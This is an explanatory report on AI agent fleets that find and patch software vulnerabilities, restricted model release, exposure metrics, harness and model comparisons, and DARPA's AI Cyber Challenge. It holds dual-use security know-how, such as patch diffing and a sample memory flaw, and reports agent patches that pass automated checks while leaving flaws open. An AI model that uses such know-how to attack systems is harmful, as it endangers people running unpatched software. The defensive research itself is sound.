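# AI Security Agent Fleets and Restricted Model Release: Effects on Misuse and Vulnerability Exposure

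## The question and the terms it needs

AI models can now search software for security flaws, write code to exploit them, and write the repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program for defenders, reports that one unreleased model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Such a model is useful to both defenders and attackers, because knowledge of a flaw can be used to repair it or to break in. Before release, the developer can put many copies of the model to work for defenders, in the hope that they repair flaws before attackers reach them. It can also limit who may use the model, or do both by giving the model only to chosen defenders. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the large AI developers' safety frameworks address whether to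 release a model, but not when or in what order to give people access.

Judging the choice requires knowing what it is supposed to reduce. Two candidates are misuse, which is the use of a model to attack systems without permission, and exposure, which is roughly how many systems are open to attack and for how long. Exposure needs a more exact definition, which depends on the stages a flaw goes through.

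### The life of a vulnerability

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a program's design or implementation that someone can exploit to compromise the program's security or functionality. An exploit is the code or procedure that does this. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

A vulnerability begins when a developer ships code that contains it. Years can pass before anyone finds it. A well-meaning finder reports it to the maintainers, the people or company responsible for the software. The maintainers write and test a fix, then publish it as a patch. The people who run the software then install the patch, one machine or one organisation at a time. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) gave an early account of this sequence and warned that the steps don't always follow this order. Creation,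 discovery and first disclosure must happen in that order, but after that, widespread knowledge of the flaw, a fix and a ready-made attack script can come in any order.

How software reaches its users also affects how soon a fix protects them. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a model from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, distinguishes between when a fix is ready and when it is in place. A company that runs its own web service can install a fix as soon as it has one, without telling anyone outside. Customers who run the software themselves must first learn that a fix exists, and attackers usually learn of it at the same time.

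Attackers can enter at several points in this sequence. They may find the flaw and secretly exploit it before the maintainers know it exists. Among flaws that attackers exploit, early exploitation has become common. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few very early attacks can lower this mean considerably, so it does not describe the typical flaw.

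Attackers may also find the flaw independently while the maintainers are still working on a fix, or they may wait for the patch. Anyone can compare the patched program with the old one, which is called diffing, and the difference often reveals the flaw. Landolt and colleagues write that the time from published patch to working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Although a patch protects the people who install it, publishing it therefore endangers those who have not yet done so.

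The second group can stay large for a long time. Arbaugh and colleagues traced one such case, phf, a small program that came with two early web servers and allowed outsiders to run commands on them. Its flaw became public on 5 February 1996, and corrections followed within weeks. A ready-made attack script appeared in June, and reported break-ins rose markedly from August and continued through November 1998. With modern software, a fix may have to go through more steps before it reaches users, because many products contain code that somebody else maintains. *Aftershock* (2026) measures one such delay on Android, which builds on the Linux kernel. It covers 201 cases in which a version of Android's kernel eventually received a Linux fix. In 39.3% of them, that version still lacked the fix 30 days after it appeared in Linux, and phone owners still had to install the fix once Android's kernel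 had it.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) concludes from simple mathematical models that installing patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of either exploits or patches.

### Zero-days, severity and disclosure

The term zero-day has two common meanings. Anthropic uses it for a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND's study of a private collection of such flaws, defines it as a flaw with no publicly available fix. A flaw that was reported yesterday but has not been fixed is a zero-day only by RAND's definition. That broader definition is more convenient because users have no patch whether the maintainers are unaware of the flaw or have not yet fixed it.

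Once a flaw is public, it normally receives an identifier in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same number. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used a copy that held 418,263 records in November 2026. Many records name the software version that contains the fix, but the format has no field for that version's release date.

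Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it, usually on a scale from low to critical. The rating is partly a matter of judgement, finders and maintainers disagree about it, and it is a poor guide to whether an attack will follow. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by the vulnerability-management software vendor Qualys, counts 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, of which only 357 (0.74%) were remotely exploitable, already in use by attackers and accompanied by working demonstration code. The rest could still matter later, but a defender with limited time would not give every flaw equal priority. Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether someone has already reported it.

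Coordinated disclosure is the custom by which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. The deadline should give maintainers enough time to write a patch but not so much that they put it off. AI developers have begun to shorten it. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the 90-day limit applies to reports made before 1 January 2027. From that date maintainers will have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, and the target falls to seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The company generally waits another 30 days after a patch appears before it publishes full technical details, to give users time to install it. Diffing can make that wait less useful, since an attacker who has the patch may not need the details.

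### Agents and the two defensive jobs

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a debugger or a network connection. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies these tools and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) calls the model and harness together an agent system. A test result applies to the whole system, because the same model may do better or worse in a different harness.

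CSET describes how one agent can read a software library, write small test programs for the library's public functions, and run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. The agent then interprets the failures and proposes a fix. An agent fleet is many agents working in parallel on a shared task, with software that assigns the work and combines the results. Security writers also use "fleet" to mean all the machines that need a patch.

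Defenders can give agents two jobs. One is to find and fix flaws, which affects exposure. The other is to watch for signs of an attack in how people use a model, so that the developer can block a request or close an account, which affects misuse.

Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the other. If a developer closes every account whose owner tries to break into a hospital, the hospital's unpatched servers remain just as open to attackers who use a different model or none. The developer also cannot monitor use of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. A fall in detected misuse may only mean that attackers have switched to other tools. Patching protects more widely because it closes a flaw to every attacker, whatever tools they use. But it does not stop a user from asking a model to write phishing messages, which trick people into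 giving away passwords.

### Exposure as a quantity

To measure exposure, take one flaw and count the unpatched systems on each day that attackers can exploit it. Add up the days, then do the same for every other flaw:

$$E = \sum_{v}\ \sum_{t \ge a_v} N_v(t)$$

Here $a_v$ is the first day some attacker can exploit flaw $v$, and $N_v(t)$ is the number of systems still unpatched on day $t$. Qualys uses nearly the same quantity and measures it in what it calls exposure-days. In this unit, 400 machines open for one day count as 400, and the same machines open for 100 days count as 40,000.

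The sum treats all machines alike, although a power station's control computer matters more than a spare laptop and a firewall may block the attack on some machines. It still shows where each measure could act. Fleets that find and fix flaws can make $N_v(t)$ fall sooner. Restricting a model can move $a_v$ later if attackers have no good substitute. Either measure can also increase the sum. A patch moves $a_v$ earlier if it reveals a flaw that no attacker knew about, and a restriction slows the defenders it excludes.

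Neither term is easy to observe. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7% of them. Most of their exploitation dates are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after attacks began. The dates when organisations install fixes are generally not public. Any figure for worldwide exposure is therefore an estimate from samples.

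Finding a flaw removes no exposure until somebody installs a patch, so counting the flaws found does not fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, which is evidence of what the model can do. Faghani's *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the handling of findings as a queue. If valid findings arrive faster than an organisation can deal with them, the backlog grows, triage gets worse, and dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which also presents a mathematical model, treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In that model, defenders who improve only their patching can still fall behind because they find flaws too slowly.

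There is an older and more basic doubt about counting. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked what happens when a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows. Reporting it leads to a public patch, attackers learn of the flaw, and the machines that are slow to update suffer break-ins at a total cost of $C_{pub}$. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability $p$. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, at a cost of $C_{priv}$, and then the public phase as well. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

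$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If the secret phase does a quarter as much harm as the public one, $p$ has to exceed 80%. Rescorla's data could not rule out that $p$ was very low, in which case much work on finding flaws would have done no measurable good. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI now lets many parties find the same flaw independently and cheaply, which raises $p$ and with it the value of finding flaws first. How far AI raises $p$ for a given flaw is still unknown, and counting findings does not measure it.

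### What a clean comparison would need

To learn what fleets and restrictions each contribute, one would want to observe exposure and misuse under four conditions.

| | Model open to everyone | Model restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **No defensive fleets** | Neither measure | Restriction only |
| **Defensive fleets at work** | Fleets only | Both measures |

Comparing "fleets only" with "neither" would show the effect of fleets when attackers have the same model, and comparing "restriction only" with "neither" would show the effect of withholding the model when defenders gain nothing from it. The "both" condition would then show whether the two measures reinforce each other or largely overlap.

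Faghani simulated a similar comparison with two other measures. One doubled the capacity for repairs, and the other was segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in spreads less easily. In a network of 260 systems, with discovery running at eight times its normal speed, the damage index ended at 0.657 with extra repairs alone, 0.828 with segmentation alone and 0.623 with both. Adding segmentation to the extra repairs lowered the index by 0.034, while adding the extra repairs to segmentation lowered it by 0.205. No one could have told from the combined run alone which measure reduced the damage more.

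Most real programmes fall under "both", so outside a simulation researchers can usually observe only the combined condition. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic withheld a model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to scan their code. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if the same model had gone to everyone or to no one, and rival developers release their own models in the meantime. Even defenders who use a generally available model may not be in the "fleets only" condition, because developers such as Anthropic block some security work on their public models and relax those filters for professionals who pass a check.

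## How groups of agents search code for vulnerabilities

The simplest way to search code with agents is to give each agent a file or a project and ask it to find vulnerabilities. Google's Big Sleep was an early example. In 2024, Google had it examine a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database program, and it found a flaw loosely related to that change before the software's release (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*). Larger systems now split the search into stages and give each stage its own agents, partly so that some agents can check what others report.

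### One search, step by step

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, a harness that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won a competition for automated bug-finding and repair run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, uses a similar tool to review clients' source code. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes the tool's stages.

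**Mapping the code.** MDASH first indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker's data can enter the program. In Mandiant's tool, an "explorer" agent identifies the kind of software and which directories to skip, such as those that hold only tests. Other agents study areas such as login and permissions, and another combines their notes into a threat model, a description of who might attack the program and through which parts. A consultant checks the threat model before the search continues because every later stage relies on it. Older analysis tools still help with mapping. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the Microsoft lab behind this work, explains that these tools trace which function calls which far more cheaply than a model that must read all the source code.

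MDASH divides the work by type of flaw, with each specialised "auditor" agent looking for one kind. According to Kim, this is because a model asked broadly to find bugs spends much of its time working out what counts as a bug, while a single prompt that lists every kind distracts it. The team writes new specialists by studying past vulnerabilities that the existing agents missed. A general-purpose agent also runs all the time and catches more than half of all bugs, though these are relatively shallow. Mandiant instead divides the work by location in the code. A small, cheap model reads every file to find where user input enters, and then, for each chosen entry point, an agent collects the relevant code from the rest of the project.

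**Forming hypotheses.** The auditors then propose possible flaws and give their evidence. One flaw that MDASH found in Windows shows why this can be hard. A service that sets up encrypted network connections copied a record containing the address of a block of memory. The program later released the block once for each copy, and releasing the same memory twice can let an attacker take control. On many VPN servers, a stranger could trigger the flaw with two network packets. The relevant code spans six files. The best clue was code elsewhere in the same software that handled such a copy correctly, and an agent that reads only one file cannot compare the two.

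Mandiant uses one agent to check whether users can reach functions meant for someone else, and another to trace user input to dangerous operations, such as database commands. Both agents should suggest many possible vulnerabilities at this stage, but the consultant sets a confidence threshold to keep the number manageable.

**Challenging candidates.** MDASH passes each candidate vulnerability to "debater" agents. One plays a defensive software developer, who might reply that the program is meant to behave that way, and another plays an exploit writer. A majority vote decides. A disputed candidate stays in the system with a lower confidence mark, and later stages check it more thoroughly. Mandiant runs several validation agents at a high "temperature", which makes their answers more varied, and a final agent weighs their verdicts.

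**Removing duplicates.** Different agents often report the same flaw in different words. MDASH merges these reports, for example by grouping those that one patch would fix, so that it does not have to reproduce the same flaw repeatedly in the next stage.

To reproduce a suspected flaw, a "prover" agent builds an input that should trigger it and runs the program on that input. For a PDF viewer, the input would be a PDF file that makes the viewer crash. A crash shows that the faulty code is reachable, but not that an attacker could take control of the program. Kim's lab is working on automating that further step. Testing some programs requires special knowledge. For CLFS, the Windows component that manages log files, Microsoft's engineers wrote a plugin that builds log files in the right format. Mandiant leaves reproduction to its consultants, who discard any finding they cannot confirm.

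**Ranking by severity.** Mandiant's tool gives each finding a risk rating before consultants review it. Models are often wrong about severity, even when the flaw is real. Anthropic reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source code that one of its models had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed the rating for only 62.4%.

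### How Microsoft and Mandiant tested their systems

Microsoft published four tests on known flaws and one set of new discoveries.

| Material | What the agents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive, an unpublished practice driver | Find 21 planted flaws | All 21, with no false alarms |
| Old versions of CLFS | Find 28 flaws confirmed over five years | 96% |
| Old versions of the main Windows networking component | Find 7 flaws confirmed over five years | 100% |
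| CyberGym, a public benchmark | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 88.45% |
| Current Windows networking and login code | Find unknown flaws | 16, of which 4 critical |

Microsoft had never published StorageDrive, so no model could have memorised the answers. But it is one small program, the figures come from a single run, and planted flaws may be easier to notice than accidental ones. The tests on old Windows code use real flaws, but Microsoft cautions that the results don't predict what share of future flaws MDASH will find. The results may also overstate the system's ability, since its specialists were derived from past vulnerabilities and their patches.

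CyberGym tests only part of the search for vulnerabilities because it gives agents a high-level description of the flaw. MDASH's failures show how much this description helps. Of the cases in which MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% had vague descriptions that named no function or file. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents must find a flaw and then repair it, identifies finding the flaw as the main bottleneck.

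The 16 new flaws are the best evidence that MDASH is useful in practice, because Microsoft confirmed and patched them. Nobody knows how many others it missed. Microsoft has since extended its research to the Linux kernel, as Kim (2026) describes in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*.

Mandiant's main result is that its tool found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during an investigation into the theft of a company's source code. Over ten months, Mandiant has also obtained 12 CVE identifiers for flaws in open-source projects and web extensions, and about a dozen more flaws are in disclosure. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that a person reproduces every finding before it counts. Mandiant tests each major version of the tool on programs its consultants wrote for that purpose, so that models cannot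 have memorised the flaws. It has not published detection or false-alarm rates from those tests, which makes the tool hard to compare with MDASH.

### Why repeated runs find more

A model may follow a different path through the same code each time it runs, so a second run can find what the first one missed. Suppose that each run finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, and that the runs are independent. The chance that all $k$ runs miss it is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one finds it is

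$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.3, one run finds the flaw 30% of the time, three runs 66% and ten runs 97%.

In practice, repeated runs help less than this because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability per run of finding any given flaw in the easier half of a program's flaws, and can never find the rest. A single run still finds 30% of all the flaws on average. Three runs find 94% of the easier half, or 47% of the total, and no number of runs can find more than 50%.

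Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. Copies that search code for vulnerabilities may well overlook the same flaws.

Using several different models helps, but they miss many of the same flaws. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents saw the change and the surrounding code, with no hint about the flaw. One of the eight, Claude Opus 5.5, graded all the reports and gave credit only for a correct explanation of the cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded Opus's reports, the verdict differed on only seven tasks. The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. If their misses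 had been independent, fewer than one flaw would be expected to escape all of them, but 23 did. Three of the best models together found 238 flaws, and the other five added only four. The shared misses could be due to shared training data, especially difficult flaws, or mistakes by the grading model.

The security company Aikido tested repetition by running ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models, but that more coverage also means more findings to check. By the same formula, a false alarm that appears in 10% of runs has a 27% chance of appearing at least once in three. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when a later stage can reject wrong answers with little effort.

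### Firefox and Cloudflare

Firefox has been the subject of two large searches. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which Anthropic's researchers ran with Claude Opus 4.6. They started with old versions of Firefox, where the model could reproduce many known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, they moved on to the current version, where anything it found would be new.

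The researchers started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. The model reported a memory flaw after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked it and filed a report with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, including unchecked ones. The researchers eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports.

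The search found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Most of the fixes were released in Firefox 148. Some of the other reports described crashes unrelated to security.

The second search used Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model from Project Glasswing. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, about 12 times as many as in the first search.

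Mozilla assessed the first group and fixed the second, so neither total depends only on a model's output. The difference between the totals is much weaker evidence about the models. Anthropic's staff ran the first search, and Mozilla ran the second after it had begun its own experiments with Claude. No one held constant the working time, the computing budget, the harness or the parts of Firefox covered. Anthropic also doesn't break down the 271 by severity. A better model probably explains some of the increase, but a larger effort by people who knew the code better could also explain some of it.

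Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and classed 400 of them as high or critical. Its team considers the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. The counts are Cloudflare's own, reported by Anthropic, which gives no figure for the false-alarm rate. Cloudflare did not run a parallel search of the same code with a public model or human testers, so it is unclear how many of the bugs it would have found without Mythos Preview.

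### Model, harness or number of agents

Microsoft credits the system around the model, saying that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input." It has a commercial interest in this view because it offers MDASH to customers. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) mentions that these include selected US government agencies.

Its main evidence is the CyberGym benchmark, where MDASH scored about five points more than the next system while using only generally available models. A later version scored higher. It sends up to 90% of its queries to a small model that Microsoft trained for security work and the rest to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, puts its score at 95.95%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. The report puts the system's cost at roughly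 half that of other leading models.

These scores show that a good harness can help less capable models outperform stronger ones at reproducing flaws from a description. Microsoft did not report how the same models score without MDASH, so the scores don't show how much of the result comes from the harness.

Yang and colleagues tested the effects of the harness and the model separately. They changed the harness while keeping the model and its reasoning effort the same, and they compared two models in one harness.

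| What changed | What stayed the same | Flaws found before | Flaws found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General coding harness to OpenAI's Codex Security | GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 47.5% |
| General coding harness to Anthropic's Defending Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.6 sol to GPT-6 sol | General coding harness | 55.8% | 76.2% |

Changing the model made more than twice as much difference as either change of harness. Of the flaws that only one of the two models found, GPT-6 sol found 58 and its predecessor found four.

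Codex Security did worse mainly because it often reported nothing, even though it cost about five times as much to run. Reporting less could make sense for users who hate false alarms, which the study did not measure. Defending Code did better, at about ten times the usual cost. It found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed in the general harnesses, but each of those six reports contained at least 14 findings for a developer to read.

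The study may understate the value of a harness because every task began with the change that introduced the flaw, so the agents did not have to map a large program or decide where to look. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses For Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu et al., 2026) reports bigger effects on public benchmarks, where changing the harness but keeping the same model can change success rates several-fold.

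*Reinforcement Building* (2026) suggests one way a harness can help, although its agents repaired flaws rather than searching for them. One model's main failing was stopping before it had checked its patch. An automatically designed harness reduced the check to a single command and required the agent to run it before finishing. The model then succeeded more often, although it had learned nothing new about the vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues similarly say that tools for testing its own results helped a model find flaws in Firefox.

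The effect of the number of agents is harder to isolate, because more agents usually use more computing power. Anthropic compared two ways of organising copies of Mythos Preview on 15 open-source projects. In the first, each agent worked alone on an assigned part of the code. In the second, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings, while a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

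The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The cooperating group found 266 using 27 million tokens, or about three times as many flaws per token. However, the independent agents had been confined to the core code, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Cooperation therefore helped mostly by letting agents move to code where flaws were easier to find. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

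In the same experiment, a cooperating group of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, while the group running Mythos Preview found 266. This is another indication that the model matters, although the two groups may have used different numbers of tokens.

### Can smaller and public models find the same flaws?

Several groups have used public models to find the kind of flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a harness called IronCurtain, which reproduced some of the strongest models' findings and then found new zero-days. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Another harness, *Revelio*, used two of Anthropic's smaller models to scan nine projects for about $300 in total, and found real flaws.

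SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* tested an even smaller model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that ran entirely on a laptop. In two applications, it produced about as many findings as much larger models did, although similar numbers of findings do not necessarily mean similar numbers of real flaws.

Evidence also suggests that the strongest public models caught up quickly. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, May 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, a generally available model, comparable to Mythos. The post also mentions an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well but needed more guidance from its user.

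The usual objection to such comparisons is that they show the smaller model code already known to contain a flaw, which removes most of the search. For example, a model that recognises 90% of flawed files but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones would look excellent if it were shown only the flawed file. On the nearly 6,000 files of the first Firefox search, it would raise about 300 false alarms.

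Models may miss a vulnerability even when given the right file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five public models on a file from the OpenBSD operating system in which Mythos had found a flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran each model eight times with a simple request to find the vulnerability. None of the 40 runs gave a completely correct answer. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight runs but only once as its main finding. The test used almost no harness, and a better one might have improved the results.

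Graders can also be too generous. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 68% of the models' misses included a finding in a file that held the flaw, but with the wrong explanation. The researchers also had the models review code in which the flaw had been repaired. If they had counted any finding in the right file as correct, they would have credited the models with finding the flaw in 74.9% of those reviews.

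The objection is weaker for searches that find new flaws, because nobody could have told the model where to look. Examples are IronCurtain's zero-days and the 22 Firefox flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with a public model. These results are good evidence that an attacker or defender without access to Mythos can find serious flaws in well-tested software, but they don't show that public models can find as many, or the same ones, for the same effort.

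## Writing and testing fixes automatically

An agent that repairs a flaw usually starts with an input that makes the program crash. It edits the code until the crash stops and the program's existing tests pass. Software can run both checks without human help, but a patch can pass them and still be wrong.

### One flaw and three patches

The program below stores a name of up to 16 characters, which it can print or save to a file.

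```c
char name[16];
unsigned length;

void read_name(const char *input, unsigned n) {
    length = n;                       /* the mistake: n may exceed 16 */
    memcpy(name, input, n < 16 ? n : 16);
}
void print_name(void) {
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < length; i++) putchar(name[i]);
}
void save_name(FILE *f) {
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < length; i++) putc(name[i], f);
}
```

If someone enters a 40-character name, `read_name` stores the first 16 characters but records the length as 40. `print_name` then reads 24 characters too many, from memory that might hold a password. Developers can catch this with a sanitizer, a testing tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The sanitizer's report would point to `print_name`, although the mistake is in `read_name`.

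| Patch | Printing the long name | Saving the long name | Entering a 16-character name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_name` prints nothing if `length` exceeds 16 | No crash | Still reads too far | Works |
| `read_name` refuses names of 16 or more characters | No crash | Safe | Refused |
| `read_name` records a length of at most 16 | No crash | Safe | Works |

All three patches stop the reported crash, and they also pass the existing tests if those use only short names. But the change to `print_name` leaves the flaw open to anyone who saves a long name, a mistake CSET calls "patching the exploit". Refusing 16-character names removes the flaw but breaks a legitimate use.

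### From crash report to finished patch

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, studied the seven systems in the competition's final, which Team Atlanta won. All seven wrote patches in much the same way. An agent works out the cause of the bug, edits the code and tests the result, and mistakes can occur at each step. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again.

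A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, but it can be misleading. For Mongoose, a networking library, the reports listed the original source files, but the build used a merged copy of them, and agents repaired the originals and missed the copy. An endless loop is harder to diagnose because it may leave no useful crash report.

Agents often fail to locate the cause of a flaw even when they have a good report. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, examined 24 flaws that an earlier tool, PatchAgent, had failed to repair in ten tries each. PatchAgent never looked at the right place for nine of the flaws, and for another nine it looked at the right line but then moved on to other code and edited something else.

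Fixing code correctly can require knowledge of the particular program. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, some agents relied on a packet's stated length, which an attacker can falsify. Other edits created new bugs. One made part of a function unreachable, and another caused a memory leak.

The agent must then rebuild the program, which is hard if it doesn't know how. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) gave an agent build and test instructions for 25 flaws in C and C++ programs, and the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. Large programs also take a long time to build. In the DARPA final, building Wireshark used up most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed for each flaw.

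A fix that doesn't work may still pass when the triggering input is run again, because some flaws don't cause a crash every time. One flaw in the final appeared only on the second run. Le and colleagues therefore run each input ten times.

Finally, existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a patch changes. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was an empty list. Le and colleagues describe a cautious patch that stops the crash by rejecting endpoints of different types. The patch passes PHP's older tests but also rejects a number paired with a number written as text, which PHP is meant to accept.

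### The DARPA final in 2025

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US health research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on open-source C and Java programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that models could not have memorised the fixes. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones were penalised.

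Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. That is 86% and 68% of the 63 planted flaws, compared with 37% and 25% in the 2024 semifinal, as DARPA reports. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average of 45 minutes per patch and a total of 70 planted flaws, which would lower the shares to 77% and 61%.

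The average cost was about $152 per successful task. This average covers proving flaws and assessing reports as well as writing patches, and it excludes the cost of developing the systems. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

The pooled results hide large differences between teams. Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more points than the runner-up, partly because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. About 84% of its patches were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two other teams. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belong to Team Atlanta, conclude that a system that reliably used basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

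The finalists then worked on real software for another $1.4 million in prizes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### Ten agents on the same 63 flaws

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested general coding agents on the planted flaws from the final, using ten combinations of four agent frameworks and five models. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Codex CLI ran GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3 Pro. Copilot ran all five models.

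Each agent received the code, an input that crashed it and the crash log, and had up to three attempts to write a patch. After each attempt, software applied the patch, compiled the program, ran its tests and replayed the crashing input. The researchers then read all 630 final patches and cross-checked 456 of them. They judged a patch wrong if it passed the automated checks but didn't correctly fix the flaw, for example because it added a new bug or changed what the program does.

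The best configurations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest repaired about 36 (57%). Depending on the configuration, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong.

Agents had improved since 2025, when Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 33 of the flaws and 38% of its passing patches were wrong. The comparison probably understates the progress, because the 2025 result pools three runs while each 2026 configuration ran only once. Small differences between the 2026 configurations could therefore be chance. The model generally mattered more than the framework, and Copilot often did at least as well as a model's own framework.

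The researchers sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, sometimes listing a patch under more than one.

| Problem | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Added a correct check, but also an early exit that skips later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting a size that was off by one |
| Added too weak a check | 28 | Limited memory requests but still allowed huge ones |
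| Used the wrong function or type | 15 | Trusted a length supplied by the attacker |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | Restricted a dangerous feature that should have been switched off |
| Divided the reviewers | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect repairs |

Team Atlanta also tried combining agents. Several agents each wrote a patch for the same flaw, and another agent compared the patches that had passed the automated checks and chose one, with no further tests to rely on. This can help only when at least one of the patches is correct. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, selection beat every individual agent for almost all group sizes from three to ten, and tied with the best one otherwise. Groups of three did best on average, and adding more agents raised the cost without reliably improving the result.

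### Measuring the gap between passing and correct

Reviewing patches by hand is slow, so researchers have built stricter automated tests. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so that adding a check where the program crashed would not be enough.

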